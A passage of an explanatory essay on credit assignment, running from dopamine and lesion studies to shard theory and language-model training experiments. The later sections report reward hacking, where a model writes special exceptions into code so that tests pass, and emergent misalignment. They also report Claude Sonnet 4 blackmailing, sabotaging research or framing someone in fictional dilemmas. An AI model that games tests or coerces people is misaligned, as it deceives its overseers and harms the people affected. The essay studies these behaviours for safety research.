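Intact monkeys made the same errors to a lesser degree, which suggests that the lesion exposed a cruder kind of learning that was already present. A further test by Walton and colleagues supports this. When they kept each picture's chance of reward fixed but made rewards scarce, the monkeys with lesions were slow to find the best picture even without a reversal. Scarce rewards lead a monkey to keep trying different pictures, so its recent choices are a poor guide to which one produced the reward.

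Three monkeys in each group is a small sample, and later work has located the critical region elsewhere. The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* places it in area 47/12o, at the outer edge of the orbitofrontal cortex, rather than in areas 11 and 13, which Walton and colleagues targeted. It cites lesion studies and studies that disrupted 47/12o with ultrasound. Later work gives more support to the distinction between precise and crude crediting. *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* reports both kinds in people and uses brain imaging to link the precise kind to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex.

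### Does dopamine predict forwards or look back?

Most theories of learning from reward give a central role to dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release. In the standard account, short bursts of dopamine act as a temporal-difference error. An unexpected reward causes a burst, and once a cue reliably predicts the reward, the burst comes mainly after the cue. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely matched the calculated error.

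Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that the brain instead looks back from each reward and checks whether a cue came before it more often than chance would predict. Looking back can give a very different answer from looking forward. If a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the backward association is 100% and the forward one is 10%. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

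P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

They compared the two accounts in eleven tests on mice, and the results of all eleven favoured looking back. In one test, mice with no experience of the laboratory received sugar water at random moments. Their dopamine response grew, whereas under the standard account it should have shrunk slightly as they came to expect sugar in the laboratory. In another, one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar, much like the chain A, B, C. The responses to both cues grew together, although temporal-difference learning should credit the second cue first. The researchers then suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. Every mouse still learned, although under the standard model this should have prevented learning.

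Jeong and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out every temporal-difference model. Such a model's predictions depend on which states the researcher assumes the animal can tell apart, and the choice of states has "unlimited flexibility".

The main reply came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour, A, led to water 75% of the time, and then doubled the number of rewards by adding water on trials without A. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others a new odour announced it. In both groups, A came before half of the rewards. But anticipatory licking after A decreased only in the mice given unannounced water, and their dopamine response to A also fell more.

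A temporal-difference model can explain the difference if it includes suitable states for the time between trials. Unannounced water makes that time more valuable, so the arrival of A is less of an improvement. A model with no states between trials instead predicts no change in either group, and one that times the gap perfectly predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks by temporal-difference learning, and the networks developed suitable states by themselves, which partly answers the complaint about flexibility.

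In 2026 the laboratory behind the look-back account reported two more results. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, paired a tone with sugar about once a minute for some mice and about once every ten minutes for others. Mice given a pairing every minute needed an average of 94 pairings to learn, while those given one every ten minutes needed about 9, so both groups took roughly the same total time. The look-back model predicts this because it updates the association only when a reward arrives, and each update is larger when rewards are rarer. The relationship held for gaps between rewards of 30 seconds to ten minutes but not for gaps of an hour, when the mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

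The common temporal-difference models that Burke and colleagues tried did not reproduce this pattern, but one came fairly close when they gave it a learning rate that grew with the time between rewards. The finding is therefore better evidence against a fixed learning rate than against temporal-difference errors.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) reports the other result, which concerns forgetting. Mice heard two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time. The researchers then stopped rewarding A until the mice no longer licked after it. During this stage, one group heard only A, while the other also heard B and still got sugar after it. When the researchers rewarded A again, the first group relearned it within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had to learn A originally, and 40% of those mice never relearned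 it.

In the look-back model, the memory of what usually comes before a reward can change only when a reward arrives. Hearing A without sugar therefore suppresses the licking but leaves the memory intact, while getting sugar without A erases the memory. When the researchers suppressed dopamine during B's rewards, the memory of A survived. They also found that rapid relearning depended on activity in the orbitofrontal cortex at the time of reward, which fits that region's role in Walton's monkeys.

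The dispute remains open, since the announced rewards are hard to reconcile with the look-back account, and the erased memories with most of its rivals. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting neutral cues, so it cannot be only a measure of reward. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that when extra rewards weaken a cue, anticipatory licking follows dopamine rather than learned value. If so, licking, which most of these experiments rely on, is an imperfect measure of what an animal has learned.

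### What the experiments leave open

Settling the dispute about dopamine would not explain how synapses learn. Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, so, as Harnett puts it, "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". The dopamine experiments and Walton's lesions address which cue or choice gets the credit. Feedback alignment and the dendrite recordings address how a particular neuron could get its own learning signal, but they do not explain how an animal links a reward to a choice it made several minutes earlier. Harnett's mice did not have to make such a link, because the stripes showed them their progress continuously.

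None of these experiments tests what an animal comes to care about. The mouse studies mostly gave water or sugar water to thirsty animals, so the researchers could assume the mice wanted the drink and measure what they learned about when it would come. If a mouse licks after a tone, it has learned to expect sugar, but the licking does not show whether the mouse has come to want the tone for its own sake.

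## How did credit assignment become a claim about values, and does the claim hold?

When Minsky warned that a machine's values might drift, he meant its predictions of reward. In shard theory, a value is something that steers an agent's choices because the agent cares about it, and credit assignment creates these values. The term "credit assignment" had already become much broader by the time shard theory appeared in 2022.

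Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) applies the term to anyone or anything that carries out a task using a strategy made of interacting pieces, such as rules, people or parts of a neural network. The problem is "turning feedback into strategy improvements", where the feedback might be money or a reward. Voters who judge a government by its record are assigning credit in this sense, and natural selection counts as a crude algorithm for it. This definition covers almost all learning, but it draws attention to a way any such system can fail.

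Demski's example is a type of program that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, in which many small rules traded in a virtual economy. Under Holland's "bucket brigade", a rule that produced a good output was paid and passed part of the payment back to the rule that had activated it, which did the same in turn. If each rule passes on half, a final rule that earns 8 sends 4 to the one before it, which sends 2 to the one before that. But a rule can collect its 4 for activating a useful rule that would have run anyway. Demski calls such rules parasites. They accumulated money without contributing anything, and the problem proved hard to solve. Some researchers gave up on crediting single rules and scored whole sets instead. Demski regards backpropagation as essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do.

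Holland considered a parasite a fault because it was a rule that received credit it did not deserve. Shard theory starts from the same gap between what deserves credit and what receives it, but concerns the kind of agent that results.

### Reward as a cause of change

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the idea that a system trained with reward will come to want reward once it is clever enough. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

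His main example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These may include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop is close, and the routine for taking out a wallet. None of these is about reward, so the person becomes more likely to go for pizza with friends without coming to seek reward itself.

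Turner then imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that got the trash into the can. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself, but its training has never strengthened choosing an action in order to get the button pressed. Pressing the button might also make the robot stop caring about trash, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

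Some learning algorithms are proven to reach the policy with the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner's view. He replies that the proofs depend on conditions that do not hold in the real world, such as exploring every option. If those conditions held for people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. If a learner gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for going to red objects as for seeking reward.

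### From juice to a concern with juice

In September 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope extended this argument to people in an essay. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Turner and Pope assume three things about the brain: most of its circuits start out more or less random and are shaped by experience; it learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next; and it also learns by reinforcement, using a fairly crude reward system that the genes specify.

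Their main example is a baby whose reward system responds to sugar. The baby has almost no idea what juice is, but it waves its arms, grabs a pouch and happens to drink some. The sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whichever computations were active beforehand, perhaps one that closes the hand when a pouch is in view. The baby now grabs at pouches more often. Another time, the pouch is out of reach and the baby gets a drink by moving towards it, so the brain also strengthens the computations that led to the movement. Meanwhile, the baby's predictive learning gives it a concept of juice that still applies when no pouch is in sight, and the strengthened computations begin to use this concept.

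Eventually the child can imagine several plans, and these computations push it towards the ones it expects to end in juice. Pope and Turner call these computations a juice shard. A shard is one or more computations, formed by past reinforcement, that influence decisions in certain contexts. They describe shards as "bidding" for plans. The juice shard responds to the child's idea of juice, so it favours plans that contain juice, whether or not the child knows anything about reward. CHAI gives a social example, in which a friend's smile triggers the reward and the brain strengthens the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke.

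Engineers want to credit the decisions that caused success, so they treat misplaced credit as a fault to fix. Shard theorists instead ask which computations were in fact strengthened, whether or not those computations caused the success, and treat the agent's values as the result. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview by David Udell, describes the theory's aim as explaining the "systematic relationships between the reinforcement schedules and learned values" of agents.

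Turner applies the idea to himself. If a friend compliments one of his essays and he thinks that this feels good because the friend approves of him, he expects to become more eager for approval. So he thinks about the careful work behind the essay, hoping that the credit will go there instead. He admits that he has no rigorous argument for the practice and follows it on a hunch. The practice can work only if credit reaches thoughts that come after the reward. The monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions did credit rewards to choices they made just afterward, but that doesn't show that people can redirect credit from one motive to another by paying attention.

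### A modest claim and a strong one

The modest claim is that reward changes the learner but need not become the learner's goal. The strong claim is that human values, and those of AI systems trained by reinforcement, come largely from such changes. Someone can accept the modest claim and still think values come mostly from somewhere else.

Even the modest claim needs careful wording. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it is not always true of policy-gradient methods. In the two-weight network, for example, if w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 0.4, the hidden unit outputs 0 and the chance of turning right is one half, whatever the input. Suppose the learner turns right and the advantage is +1. The gradient of the log-probability is 0 for w₂ and 0.2 for w₁, so the update raises w₁. The path through the hidden unit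 had no influence on that choice, but the update lets it influence later ones. The update strengthens whatever would make the rewarded action more likely, which may not be what produced the action.

### Would a wish for reward be strengthened too?

Turner raises this objection himself. If the person eating pizza was thinking about how rewarding it would be, the brain would strengthen that thought, and the person would become more of a reward seeker. He replies that reward does not automatically create thoughts about reward. By the same reasoning, a robot that always works in a blue room might learn to put trash away in order to see a blue wall, which nobody expects. He thought other concerns would form first and a concern with reward would usually stay secondary.

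The blue wall example is a good reply for a robot with one task in one room. Across many tasks, the walls change but there is always a reward, so a computation that aims at reward could get credit on every task. Turner acknowledges this possibility in his essay, but points out that training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks themselves.

Language models have made the objection stronger, because they train on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped his argument that thoughts about reward would develop too late to become central, and he considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. The many known cases of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend,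 don't settle whether such systems care about reward. A model that writes the expected answers to a set of tests into its code may care about reward, or it may only have a habit of making tests pass.

### Was the modest claim already known?

Some critics replied, with good reason, that the modest claim only restates how policy gradients work. In the policy-gradient update, reward only scales the change in weights, and nothing requires the policy to represent reward. AI safety researchers had also been discussing systems that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022.

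In his defence, Turner says that many experts believed otherwise, including himself while he wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning. He quotes a standard textbook, which defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". But that phrase can describe the algorithm's purpose without implying anything about the trained policy's goals. The essay seems most useful as a warning against confusing the two.

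The claim also has a narrower scope than the title suggests. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which learn what to do without learning to predict the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. A program built to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. People also make plans, so applying a conclusion about policy gradients to them requires further argument.

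### How much do the genes decide?

The main objection to the strong claim comes from behaviour genetics. Twin studies of more than 17,000 human traits attribute, on average, 49% of the differences between people to genetic differences. This share, called heritability, is about 40% for political values, and for some traits it rises with age. The home that siblings share usually explains little. If values grow out of experience, starting from mostly random circuits, one might expect genes to have less influence than this, especially later in life.

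Pope replied that he had expected genes to account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Genes can shape people's reward systems differently, and those systems keep operating throughout life. Two children might therefore learn different values from the same events because one finds company more rewarding. He used "random" to mean that the genome, with about 3 billion base pairs, is too small to specify most of what an adult brain contains.

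This answers the charge of inconsistency, since heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, not how they do so. But Pope also conceded that the theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, so twin studies are hardly evidence for it either. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning less local.

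### Clean answers that taught cheating

If training can strengthen more than the action it was meant to reward, a model might learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave the model programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so it could pass every test only by writing a special exception into its code. When the system prompt urged it to pass the tests even if that meant adding such an exception, it cheated 28% of the time.

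To collect only honest solutions, the researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, used a language model to filter out answers that cheated, and checked many of the rest by hand. This left 146 examples. When they fine-tuned the model on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged cheating, it cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the prompt during training, cheating fell.

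The likely source is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. In half of the examples, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong. In one example, it noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a condition to work around this, and then wrote a correct function. Although the training in effect rewarded only honest code, it also taught the model to think about cheating.

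Turner, who had suggested the idea and supervised the work, called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations. The experiment trained the model to imitate selected examples rather than using reinforcement learning, though the gradient for imitating an answer is the same as the policy gradient with an advantage of +1. One commenter, in *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, points out that the experiment shows the effect of the reasoning a model writes down. This leaves a gap between the result and Turner's essays, which are about the computation that produces the words. The gradient may reinforce a different, easier way of producing the same words.

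Other explanations are possible. A few cheats might have slipped through the filter, and Lu Wang and co-authors (2026) found in the Countdown-Code test environment that even a small fraction of cheating examples in fine-tuning data can teach a model to cheat. Missed cheats seem unlikely to explain this case, because the dataset was small enough to inspect and the effect first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The honest answers might also carry hidden traces of the model that wrote them, which only a copy of the same model would pick up, but the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o too. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheating fell, though by less than when the prompt stayed in. Training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be the most informative check, and Azarbal agreed it was worth doing.

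### When the prompt explains the bad behaviour

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did nearly the reverse by keeping the bad behaviour in the training data and adding a prompt that asked for it. In a simple case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model, tested without that prompt, answered in English but still often used capitals.

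They then studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations. They used separate datasets of reward hacking, insecure code, and harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. With insecure code, a similarly worded prompt that never mentioned the errors did not help.

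Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model as a whole. In the two-weight policy, for example, when the chance of turning right is 0.55, the gradient for a right turn contains a factor of 0.45. If a prompt raised the chance to 0.95, the factor would be 0.05, and the update would be about a ninth as large.

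The same idea can explain the clean-answers experiment. Azarbal and colleagues removed the prompt that accounted for all the talk of tests, so the model itself had to change to make such talk likely. This explanation relies only on probabilities and prompts, not on either model coming to care about anything. Both experiments support the modest claim's view that training on the same output can leave different tendencies behind, but neither tests whether reward builds values.

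The prompt does not remove the behaviour either. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out the broad misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model into an internal state closer to its state during training. This roughly fits the idea of a shard, which is active only in certain contexts, but the evidence is a correlation covering only two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5.

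### Teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used almost the same method as Azarbal and colleagues to improve a model. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas lowered this only to 15%. They then generated new examples using extra instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the new examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

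Training the model to advise users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well with 3 million tokens as the largest set of similar dilemmas did with about 85 million. It also did better on a broader test of alignment. The reasons seem to have mattered more than the actions, but the instructions may have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19%.

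Two further results are harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour by training a model to predict fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which involves no reward. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first learned from different documents about how they should behave. Pope and Turner also assumed predictive learning, but in the juice story it supplies only the concept of juice, and the concern with juice comes from reward. In language models, learning to predict text seems able to supply some of the concern as well.
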